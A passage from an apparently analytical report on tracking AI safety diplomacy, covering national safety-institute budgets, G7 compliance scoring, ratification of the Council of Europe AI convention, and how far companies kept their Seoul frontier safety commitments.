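| Cost of standing still | 4 × 69 | £276m |
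| New money | 228 − 276 | −£48m |

So the £240 million announcement was a real cut of about 17%. All of the money was formally new, because ministers had promised nothing beyond March 2026, but momentum means a rise, and the institute was going to get less than it already had. In a footnote, DSIT describes the money as enough to "maintain current operations". That may be right if the institute had one-off costs in 2025–26, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

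The final step is to compare the budget with private spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, much of it on data centers and other equipment for AI. AISI's £69 million for 2025–26 was about $93 million, or roughly a tenth of one percent of Alphabet's figure. This ratio doesn't show that the institute had too little money, because testing a model costs much less than building one. The trend is more informative than the ratio. Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $53 billion in 2024, and a public budget that stays flat while companies expand this fast has to cover many more models and uses.

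The government changed course in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million without specifying the years. If the money is spread over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, 45% more in cash than in 2025–26. Its four-year total would then be about £342 million in 2025–26 prices, £66 million more than if its budget had stayed at the 2025–26 level in real terms. The rest of the £120 million would make up for the earlier cut and inflation. Spreading the money over a longer period would make the annual increase smaller.

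This is still good evidence that the British government's interest in AI safety rose after New Delhi. The cut took effect in April 2026, but ministers had decided on it by June 2025, between Paris and New Delhi. Analysts should date a funding change by when it was decided rather than when it takes effect. The next Main Estimate should show the extra money, and if it comes out in late May again, analysts can check it before the Geneva summit.

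### The latest figures by institute

| Body | Latest figure | Date | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m for 2026–27 | May 2026 | Excludes the extra £120m |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | July 2026 | Lower bound, leaves out other staff |
| US center (CAISI) | $10m–11m a year | June and November 2026 | $28m requested, not yet law |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | 2025 | Most work on other AI policy |
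| Canada's institute | C$50m over five years | 2024 | An announcement, equal to C$10m a year |
| Singapore's institute | S$50m for its host research center | 2022 | Predates the summit series |

The Japanese and South Korean institutes are parts of larger public technology bodies. India's belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of more than 100 billion rupees (10,000 crore) that mostly pays for computing power, start-ups and skills. For all three, an analyst needs the institute's own budget line, because the parent's total would greatly overstate spending on safety. Similarly, the European AI Office's headcount doesn't show how many people work on severe risks, because the office also enforces the EU's AI Act and promotes the use of AI.

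Staff numbers are a useful check on budgets because recruiting specialists takes months and a government can't easily inflate its payroll for one press release. The British figure comes from the annual report of DSIT (2026), which also states that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced models. On its website, AISI also puts its technical staff at "over 100" and says it is growing quickly. That figure can't confirm the growth because it could mean 101 or 180.

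Dividing £69 million by 100 technical employees gives £690,000 each, far more than a civil servant earns, so much of the money must go on other things, such as computing, grants and support staff. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one example, a £5 million AISI programme with grants of up to £200,000. That £5 million may already be in the institute's budget, so adding it without checking risks counting it twice.

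Leadership vacancies can be an earlier sign of trouble than budget cuts. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes an American center that has lost staff, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its first director this year lasted only days and the next a few months. Its allocation stayed at $10 million, so tracking the budget alone would have missed these problems.

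### How budgets mislead

The headline figure in a press release often combines safety with other aims. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the October budget contained more than £700 million for AI safety and British tech firms. The Treasury lists £415 million of its package under "AI Security", but only AISI's £120 million clearly meets the rule for safety used here. Another £165 million goes to biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million goes to cyber defence. Those programmes mostly use AI to counter other threats, so they are borderline at best. Spending that clearly counts as safety is therefore at most 17% of the headline figure. The press release also mixes a yearly sum, £10 million a year to study AI's effect on jobs, with totals for unstated periods.

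Companies' contributions of computing are even harder to value. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting in. The companies set the price of the credits and would presumably spend much less than £200 million to provide them, and the laboratory may not use them all. An analyst should keep credits out of the budget total, record how much computing the laboratory receives, and note when a public body depends on the firms whose products it may have to assess.

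A budget can stay the same while the work it funds changes. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement made ten days after the institute was renamed, stresses national security and protecting citizens from crime. The institute's remit also includes child sexual abuse material, which the coding rule excludes. If a fifth of a £60 million budget went to such work, safety spending would be £48 million, and it would fall further as that share grew, even with the published budget unchanged. The American request has the same problem to a greater degree. Its $28 million would pay for tests on cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also for promoting "global adoption of American AI". Without a breakdown, the total is only an upper limit on safety spending.

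Reorganisations can make spending appear to change when it hasn't. DSIT's February 2026 memorandum shows no spending on AISI in 2024–25 and an increase of 100% the next year, which DSIT explained by saying that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". But the institute had existed under an earlier name since 2023, and DSIT itself had called the £66 million "continued investment", so the zero reflects how the department kept its accounts. The spending series may break again. In September 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) was addressed to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade". If AISI's money moves to another department's accounts, the old series will stop or drop to zero even if the institute's funding hasn't been cut.

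Budget trends should be measured in each country's own currency, and comparisons between countries should use one fixed exchange rate. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the extra £120 million into $161 million, or $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, which explains the Associated Press's statement that the American center gets about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart. That comparison therefore leaves out the extra £120 million. At $1.25 to the pound, £60 million would be $75 million.

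Some relevant spending is secret. Intelligence and defence agencies study how AI could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and Britain and the United States publish only broad totals for their intelligence services. If a government moved such work out of a public institute, its published safety budget would fall while its effort stayed the same. Analysts can't correct for this, but they can look for signs of a transfer, such as staff moving to a security agency, and avoid treating a fall in the published figure as proof that the work has stopped. In the United States, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Some see this as a threat to the center's independence, while others think it could bring more prominence and perhaps more funding.

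### Paying for the diplomacy itself

The summits have budgets too, though these are small and hard to interpret. The Swiss federal government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs to organise the Geneva summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Such an estimate may leave out policing and the salaries of civil servants who help. Sponsors can also contribute, although the government has ruled out letting them influence the agenda or the political results.

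Hosting costs depend much more on an event's size than on its subject. A summit with a trade fair will cost more than a quiet meeting of 30 governments on severe risks, even though the meeting may achieve more for safety. The host's motives also matter. *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (Netzwoche, 2026) calls the budget rather small. In it, the responsible minister says the main goal is to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. The 6 million francs are good evidence that the summit will take place, but almost no evidence about momentum on safety.

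Money for a permanent secretariat would be a better indicator, since it would have to continue after any one host lost interest. In 2025 Velasco and colleagues recommended a small core team to stay on from summit to summit, alongside staff appointed by each host. This team would preserve knowledge of earlier meetings and grow gradually, without becoming a large bureaucracy. They noted that the series still had no such team in July 2026. Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations for Geneva, but her job is tied to that summit.

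This gap may reveal little about momentum. Velasco and colleagues themselves counted the series' ability to meet regularly without a formal framework among its strengths, and it has continued to find hosts. An established secretariat can also continue out of habit after governments lose interest, as Downs's account of institutions would suggest. Creating a secretariat would therefore be stronger evidence of momentum than keeping one. The measures to record, all currently zero, are how many governments pay, for how many years, and how many staff have contracts that run beyond the next summit.

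The scientific bodies have a little more support. AISI houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, so the British government presumably pays for much of the work from its national budget. A cut to AISI could therefore weaken one of the summits' most durable products, even if other governments were as committed as before. The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and asked the secretary-general to support it "within existing resources", which at the UN usually means no new money. Governments could therefore back the panel without committing new funds. A dedicated budget line, or voluntary contributions from several countries, would be stronger evidence of commitment.

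### When domestic money is evidence of cooperation

Most of the funding described in this section is national, and a government can spend heavily on AI safety without cooperating with anyone, for example to protect its own power grid or to learn what a rival's models can do. The American budget request includes analysing advanced Chinese models, which may well improve safety but is closer to competition than diplomacy.

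National spending is evidence about cooperation when it pays for something other governments can use, such as staff assigned to the Network, tests run jointly with another institute, published methods or the secretariat of a shared report. The Treasury says the extra £120 million for AISI will help build "a shared scientific understanding" and develop technical standards. That stated purpose makes the money slightly relevant to diplomacy, but it would be much more relevant if the budget included a line for joint work.

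Cuts are stronger evidence about future cooperation than increases. Governments can't run joint tests without people who know how to test models, so closing an institute would be strong evidence that cooperation is about to weaken, while expanding one only makes more cooperation possible. For example, the budget request would more than double CAISI's funding while reducing NIST's total, excluding projects that members of Congress added, from $1,184 million to $854 million. This is a clear sign that CAISI is a priority inside the American government, but other countries will gain little from the money until the center fills its top post and starts publishing again.

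## Scoring whether governments keep their commitments

A government with a well-funded testing institute can act on its summit promises but may not. To find out whether it has, an analyst has to look for evidence of action on each promise. The G7 Research Group in Toronto has been doing this the longest, so its method is a natural starting point.

### How the G7 scores work

After each summit the group picks a set of priority commitments from the full list. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, which describes the same procedure for the larger G20, explains that the set should represent the summit's main priorities and achievements, and that each commitment must be measurable. Volunteers then search official documents and the press for anything each member has done since the day after the summit, and give the member one of three scores:

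- +1 for full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
- −1 for no compliance, or for action that goes against the commitment

The EU counts as a member, so every commitment gets eight scores. The group averages them and converts the result into a percentage:

percentage = 50 × (score + 1)

An average of +0.5 therefore becomes 75%.

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the 148 commitments from the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, using evidence up to 1 June 2026. The average compliance score was +0.61, or 80%. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which used evidence up to 28 December 2025, had put it at 75%. The final score for the 2024 summit was 92%.

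The full 671-page final report includes the evidence behind each score, so readers can check any they doubt. The group also changes scores when it finds new material, so an analyst should note the date of the version used. Figures from the tables are safer to use than those in the text. The final report's text gives border management 94% and its table gives 100%, but only the table's figure reproduces the published average.

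Two economists, George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, used an earlier method to score the economic promises of the first fifteen summits, from 1975 to 1989. They divided the change achieved by the change promised, so if leaders promised to cut inflation by four percentage points and it fell by one, the score would be 0.25. The average score was 0.317, which means governments delivered roughly a third of what they had promised. A score of +0.317 on the Toronto scale would convert to 66%, because zero on that scale means partial progress rather than none. The economists' method captures much more detail, but it only works for promises that include a number, and none of the clear safety commitments from the AI summits has one.

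### What the 91% for digital promises covers

Six of the 20 commitments fall under the digital economy.

| Commitment | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Close digital divides with developing countries | 94% | 94% |
| Sustain programmes for AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms | 75% | 88% |
| Promote investment in quantum technology | 100% | 100% |
| Promote security measures that can resist quantum computers | 63% | 88% |
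| Train people for jobs in the quantum sector | 88% | 88% |
| Adopt AI for energy systems and supply chains | 81% | 88% |
| **Average** | **83%** | **91%** |

The final average for the six commitments is about +0.81, or 91%. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) cites this figure and calls the G7 "a proven performer" in the governance of AI and quantum technology. Three of the commitments concern quantum technology, one concerns digital divides, and only two name AI. Those two each scored 88%, but both are promises to use more AI, so a government could ignore severe risks completely and still get full marks on either. The average is therefore not evidence that governments keep nine in ten of their promises on controlling AI.

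None of the 20 commitments concerns AI safety, and the list leaves out that year's one borderline promise, on the reporting scheme for AI developers. The 91% is fairly good evidence that G7 governments keep their promises to promote digital technology, but it is no evidence about whether they keep promises on AI safety.

Scott gives slightly higher digital scores for earlier summits, 97% for 2023 and 94% for 2024. Since the promises differ each year, a drop of three points a year could easily come from which ones were assessed. Scott also gives an average of 74% for the 22 digital commitments assessed since 1975, but the annual scores are safer to use because the average doesn't fit them. The lowest annual score she reports is 72% and at least three are above 90%, so even if every other year had scored 72%, the average would be over 75%.

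### Time, half marks and selection

Scores almost always rise over time. The score for each of the last five G7 summits rose by four to six points between the interim and final reports. Of the 20 Kananaskis commitments, 12 scored higher after the five months between reports, seven stayed the same and one fell. A member keeps credit for what it has done unless it reverses course. The scorers judged that the United States had done so on peace in the Middle East, and lowered its score from +1 to −1.

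An analyst should therefore compare summits only at the same stage. Between 2024 and 2025, G7 compliance fell 12 points by final scores and 13 points by interim scores. Comparing the interim score for 2025 with the final score for 2024 overstates the drop as 17 points.

The half marks for work in progress matter even more. The final report contains 160 scores: 106 are +1, 45 are 0 and nine are −1. If only full compliance counted, the result would be 66% instead of 80%. Eight governments that had started work on everything and finished nothing would score 50%, which most readers would take to mean they had kept half their promises. Printing the three counts next to the average is easy and would help prevent this misreading.

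Which commitments are scored can change the result just as much. The six digital commitments average 91%, while the other 14 average 76%, so an analyst could praise or criticise the same summit by choosing which subject to score. Nobody knows how members did on the 128 commitments outside the sample. The 20 in it were picked as priorities rather than at random, which favours promises that leaders cared about and that analysts can measure. Scoring a random 20 of the other 128 would be a useful check.

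A full mark also doesn't show that the summit caused the action. Large governments often start programmes, and a ministry that launches one in September for its own reasons earns the same +1 as a ministry that acts because of the June summit. Canada, which hosted in 2025, already had full marks on 17 of the 20 commitments by December and had no more by the following June. Its ministries may have worked fast, but a host has unusual influence over the agenda, and Canada may have proposed things it was already doing.

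### Whether high compliance means easy promises

The political scientist George Downs and two colleagues developed this suspicion into a general argument. In the 1990s, a group of scholars had found that states mostly comply with international agreements, even though nobody punishes them when they don't. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepted the finding but disputed what it meant.

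They illustrate the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member whose district has cut rehearsals by 75% goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she hasn't checked whether her own orchestras have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

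Governments choose which commitments to make, and they seldom spend months negotiating an agreement they expect to break. A high compliance rate could therefore mean that they would keep any promise, or that they only make promises they find easy to keep. To tell these apart, an analyst needs to know how ambitious the agreement is, which Downs and colleagues call its depth.

In their model, deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Suppose two countries each have tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. A deeper cut benefits both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. In their example, a threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If nobody can threaten anything, as at the AI summits, the model predicts that only very shallow promises will survive.

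The scholars they were criticising, led by Abram and Antonia Chayes, argue that states rarely set out to cheat. States fall short because the text was unclear, because they lacked staff or money, or because of social and economic changes they couldn't control. Their remedy is to settle disputes better, help struggling states and make everyone's conduct easier to see. If they are right, good compliance without punishment is a real achievement that governments can build on.

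The answer probably depends on the type of promise. Downs and colleagues limit their claim to agreements that restrain something each party would like to keep doing, such as charging tariffs or building weapons. An agreement to hold back dangerous AI models would be of this type, because a government that broke it might gain an advantage. Sharing methods for testing models is different, since a government gains little by cheating. The AI summits have mostly produced promises like that, so a good record of keeping them would be weak evidence of how governments would treat an agreement that restrained them.

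Rough evidence from the G7 suggests that easy promises don't explain the high scores. Kirton (2026), in *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, used the verbs in the 20 Kananaskis commitments to sort them by ambition. At the interim stage, members averaged 78% compliance on the 12 ambitious commitments and, he writes, only 35% on the rest.

The 35% compliance score for unambitious promises is almost certainly a mistake. With 12 promises at 78% and eight at 35%, the overall average would be 61%, but it was 75%. Kirton gives 61% as the "ambition-adjusted" score, so he seems to have halved the score for unambitious promises as a penalty and then reported the halved figure as their actual compliance. The true figure is about 70%, which makes the gap between the two groups eight points instead of 43.

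Even this gap depends on one commitment. Sorting the 20 commitments by the same verbs gives final scores of 84% for the ambitious ones and 74% for the others. The lowest score, 31%, went to a commitment in the second group to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. It counts as unambitious because "develop a roadmap" is on Kirton's list of weak verbs. But the roadmap was supposed to set minimum standards for a whole market, which is a fairly ambitious aim. If this commitment moves to the ambitious group, both groups score 80% and the relationship disappears. The G7 record therefore doesn't settle the argument.

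Counting verbs is a poor way to measure depth. *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic 2000) scored ambition out of five and asked, among other things, whether a commitment would keep the status quo or change it. That is much closer to what Downs and colleagues meant by depth. Kirton calls this kind of work pioneering but very time-consuming. The time it takes is a fair objection when there are 148 commitments to score, but not for the AI summits, which produced at most 13 on safety.

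### The same scale on the AI summits

Nobody has published scores of this kind for the AI summits. The table below uses the Toronto scale to score one government commitment from each summit, treating the signatories as a single group. Each commitment has two scores, one as of 287 days after its summit and one as of 5 December 2026, which is 287 days after the New Delhi summit.

| Commitment | What happened | After 287 days | December 2026 |
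|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park: support a network of research on frontier AI safety | Leaders declared their intent at Seoul, and the Network followed | 0 | +1 |
| Seoul (ministers): develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | The Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds | −1 | −1 |
| Paris: start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI | The UN created the panel in August 2025 and held the dialogue in July 2026 | 0 | +1 |
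| New Delhi: foster "shared understanding" of how AI can serve humanity | Almost any meeting would qualify | Not scored | Not scored |
| **Average** | | **33%** | **67%** |

The average score doubled when commitments were scored later. Comparing the Bletchley promise as it stands today with one from New Delhi would therefore give governments more than two extra years to act on the Bletchley promise.

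The score for thresholds is open to dispute. A strict coder would give −1 because ministers set themselves a deadline and it passed without published proposals in the summit's text. Governments may have worked on the subject in private, though, so a lenient coder could score it 0 as work in progress. The UN dialogue and panel cover AI governance in general, so only the Bletchley and Seoul commitments are about safety. Those two average 50% if thresholds score −1 and 75% if they score 0.

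Scoring each government separately, as the Toronto group does, would change the score again. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul leaders' statement of intent that led to the Network. If an analyst gives those 11 parties +1 on the Bletchley promise and the other 18 signatories 0, the score falls from 100% to 69%. Some of the 18 may have paid for safety research by other means. Checking this would require searching each country's records, but it would be worth the effort because a collective score doesn't show which governments signed and then left the work to others.

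The two commitments also differed in depth. Supporting a research network required little of governments that were already setting up testing bodies. Agreeing on thresholds required much more, because a government that has said publicly when a model becomes too dangerous will come under pressure to act once a company crosses that threshold. Governments kept the easier promise but not the harder one, as Downs and colleagues would predict. However, the Chayeses could reply that the thresholds were simply a difficult scientific problem with a deadline less than nine months away, and two cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

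With so few commitments, individual entries are more informative than any average. An analyst should publish the entry for each commitment, add a column for how ambitious it is, and leave out the average percentage unless a reader insists on one.

### Who keeps the record

Governments sometimes report on how well they have kept their own commitments. According to Asia Pathways, a G7 working group publishes a full accountability report every three years and narrower ones in between, but these cover promises on development, such as health and food security. The AI summits have no similar reporting process.

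The most concrete plan comes from Partnership on AI, a non-governmental organisation that offered after New Delhi to track summit commitments. In July 2026, during the UN's Global Dialogue, it announced the Global AI Progress Hub, an online record of what organisations are doing about responsible AI, and an annual report that will assess the data (Partnership on AI, 2026). The hub is to include actions that come out of international summits, and it will open to the public in spring 2027, at most a few months before the Geneva meeting.

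If it works, the hub will fill a gap, but it relies on self-reporting and covers more than safety. Partnership on AI has invited organisations to document their own actions and progress. Those with progress to show will presumably be keener to take part, and a government that has dropped a promise has little reason to report it. Completed actions alone can't produce a compliance score, which must also count the promises on which nothing happened. The hub also covers "responsible AI", including jobs and human wellbeing, so safety could make up a small share of the entries.

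The tracker's value will depend largely on whether it starts from the agreed texts. Partnership on AI's own account of the New Delhi Declaration did not keep strictly to the text. A useful first test of whether the tracker follows commitments will be to check in the spring whether it lists the Seoul ministers' thresholds and the missed deadline. If it lists only what participants say they have achieved, analysts will still need to keep their own tables.

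The Toronto group's scores could also help. The group published its interim scores for Kananaskis in March 2026, and on the same timetable its first scores for the June 2026 summit at Évian would appear before Geneva. They would cover safety only if the group selects safety-related commitments from the 182.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Ratifying a treaty is a harder test than anything in a summit declaration. A government signs a treaty to declare that it intends to join, and ratifies it to accept legal duties, usually after its parliament has agreed. Scorers don't have to judge whether a ratification deserves +1 or 0, because it has either happened or it hasn't.

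The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. It calls this the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories are 20 countries and the EU, and only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU isn't a member, so after 27 months none of those three has been secured.

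| Period | New signatures | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Opening to the eve of the Paris summit | 11 | 0 |
| During the Paris summit | 2 (Canada and Japan) | 0 |
| Between Paris and New Delhi | 6 | 0 |
| Since New Delhi | 2 | 1 |

Over matching periods of 287 days, four countries signed the treaty after Paris and two after New Delhi. This drop is weak evidence of fading political interest, because the most interested governments usually sign a treaty early and new signatures tend to decline afterwards regardless. Ratifications are the better series to follow. They rose from none to one, which is too small a change to call a trend.

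A party can ratify the convention without changing much. In a declaration attached to its ratification, the EU states that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024, before the treaty opened for signature. The convention therefore required little that the EU wasn't already doing, though it does make it harder for the EU to change course later. Duties also differ between parties. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles directly to private companies, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". An analyst who counts ratifications should also read these declarations.

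The convention also covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so most of it falls outside AI safety as defined here. It measures whether governments will accept binding duties on AI at all. This is relevant to safety only indirectly, in that a binding agreement on severe risks would have to go through the same legal steps.

Ratification is a simple measure, but people still get it wrong. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) said the convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025, after ratification by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. None of the three had ratified, and France hadn't signed separately from the EU. The change log at Overheid.nl records nothing after Albania's signature. Checking the official register takes a minute, and an analyst should do it every time.

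Ratification is too slow to show a change between one summit and the next. For example, Switzerland, the host of the Geneva summit, decided in early 2025 to ratify and signed that March. BFH's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for the justice ministry's next step. In October, Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported that the public consultation on the binding measures would begin in spring 2027, so the timetable seems to have slipped by a few months. The government will then have to study the responses and take a bill through parliament, so Switzerland will almost certainly host the summit without having ratified, even though its policy hasn't changed since before it offered to host.

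There is no treaty on severe AI risks for governments to ratify. Linda de Ventura, a Swiss member of parliament, and 14 colleagues proposed that Switzerland use the Geneva summit to launch talks on a binding agreement to control severe risks from the most capable AI. The Swiss government opposed the motion in November 2026, though it shares some of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Other governments could still propose such talks, but they are unlikely to begin in Geneva without the host's support.

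## Scoring whether companies keep their commitments

Companies have promised more about severe AI risks than governments have, and one of their promises is unusually easy to check. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the 16 companies that signed the commitments at Seoul promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. An analyst can therefore check whether each company published a framework by the deadline of 10 February 2025.

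Each company also promised that its framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a company couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. If its approach changed, it would publish an update with its reasons.

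The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows one change since publication. On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, officials added 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia, bringing the total to 20 organisations. The page doesn't show when each of the four agreed, so anyone reporting the percentage of companies that kept their commitments should state whether it is based on the original 16 organisations or all 20.

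### Counting frameworks

The quickest way to score companies is to count those that have published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 such companies in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

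That makes 60% of the 20 signatories, or 63% of the original 16. Counting IBM and Samsung would raise the figures to 70% and 75%, but the signatories promised a document about severe risks, and neither IBM's document nor Samsung's is about those.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these frameworks and in September 2026 still found only 12 companies that had published one. This method would miss any framework that a company gave privately to a regulator.

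The only three Chinese companies on the list, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, are among the six signatories without a framework. For a measure of international diplomacy, this matters more than the overall percentage. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. One of them, DeepSeek, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results, and a count of frameworks would not include that work.

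A worse flaw in the count as a measure of momentum is that a company keeps its point for publishing a framework no matter how much of the framework it later deletes.

### Grading each part of the promise

The Seoul Commitment Tracker also looks at the content. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog non-profit that made it, announced nine days after the deadline that ten of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the commitments in public. The ITU breaks this result down into six companies that had met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short. The last six are probably the four original signatories with no framework, plus IBM and Samsung.

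Of the original signatories, 63% published a framework, but only 38% kept the whole promise. The same record would score 50% on the three-point scale that the Toronto researchers use for governments.

The tracker also gives letter grades, the highest being a B− for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. The grades seem to reflect both whether a company kept its promises and how good its policy is. If six companies really met every part of the commitments, a B− for the best of them must reflect something besides compliance. The Midas Project also found that risk thresholds were vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Since the Seoul text calls for checkable thresholds, a strict coder could argue that no company fully complied.

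An analyst can avoid this argument by scoring each part separately and publishing the scores in a table with a row for each company. Useful columns would show whether the company published by the deadline, set checkable thresholds, committed to holding back a model that is too dangerous, named responsibilities, and gave reasons for later changes.

### Rating the quality of the frameworks

A framework can cover every expected topic and still commit the company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing the 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It used 65 weighted criteria in four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each framework got one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to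 100% for the highest possible standard, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers divided up the first round of scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would have reached 54%, so companies could have had much better frameworks by adopting each other's existing practices.

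The standard is deliberately much higher than anything the companies signed, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it kept a third of its Seoul promise. A company could fully comply with the Seoul text and still score low. For example, several criteria concern internal audits, risk committees and an executive in charge of risk, while the Seoul text only requires companies to assign roles and responsibilities.

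The ranking is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Without the governance group, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%. Meta finished one point above Google DeepMind, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it covers more than the frameworks. SaferAI, which produced the study, discloses that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The median of 18% excludes six companies that published nothing, and scoring them zero would lower it to about 14%.

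Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria show whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. A company could therefore set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a simpler alternative that grades frameworks from A to F on seven broad criteria. It would be quicker but would rely more on the grader's judgment.

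xAI shows how far the methods can diverge for one company.

| Way of scoring | xAI | All signatories scored |
|---|---|---|
| Does a framework exist? | Yes, but only a draft at the deadline | 12 of 20 |
| Did the company fulfil every part? | No | 6 of the original 16 |
| How good is the framework? | 16%, joint eighth | Median of 18% for 12 frameworks |

None of the three results reflects what xAI did next, and the company kept its point for having a framework. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4, whose cyberattack skills exceeded those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. The launch came without the usual report on the model's testing, though the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The version of the framework that xAI released in August no longer contained specific capability thresholds.

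A broader and more recent rating does show a decline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Mistral came last. The index covers companies' safety work as a whole, so it is a useful check on the paperwork but a poor measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments. It also grades DeepSeek, which never signed them.

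### What the White House commitments add

In 2023, before the Seoul summit, fifteen companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments to the American government. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

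The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 33%, but both scores can be right, because public evidence of having done something is a far lower bar than the nuclear industry's standards. Readers would get very different impressions of OpenAI depending on which score an article quoted.

Companies in the study did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief run it. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But they had not promised to publish their security measures, and they have decent reasons to keep them private. Some of the 16 also don't do much model development. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this, and their zeros are best read as "no public evidence". In Seoul, however, companies did promise to publish their frameworks, so a missing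 framework is a missed commitment.

Splitting promises into indicators also determines how much each promise counts, often by accident. Public reporting has seven indicators and the security of model weights has three. If all 30 indicators count equally, as OpenAI's score suggests, reporting counts more than twice as much as preventing the theft of a dangerous model. Other indicators cover watermarks, privacy and education, which fall outside AI safety as defined here. The 53% is therefore a fair summary of how well companies documented a mixed set of promises, but a poor measure of how they handle severe risks.

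The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, got the six highest scores, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. It seems more likely that companies already working on safety were the keenest to join and sign than that membership and early promises changed their behaviour.

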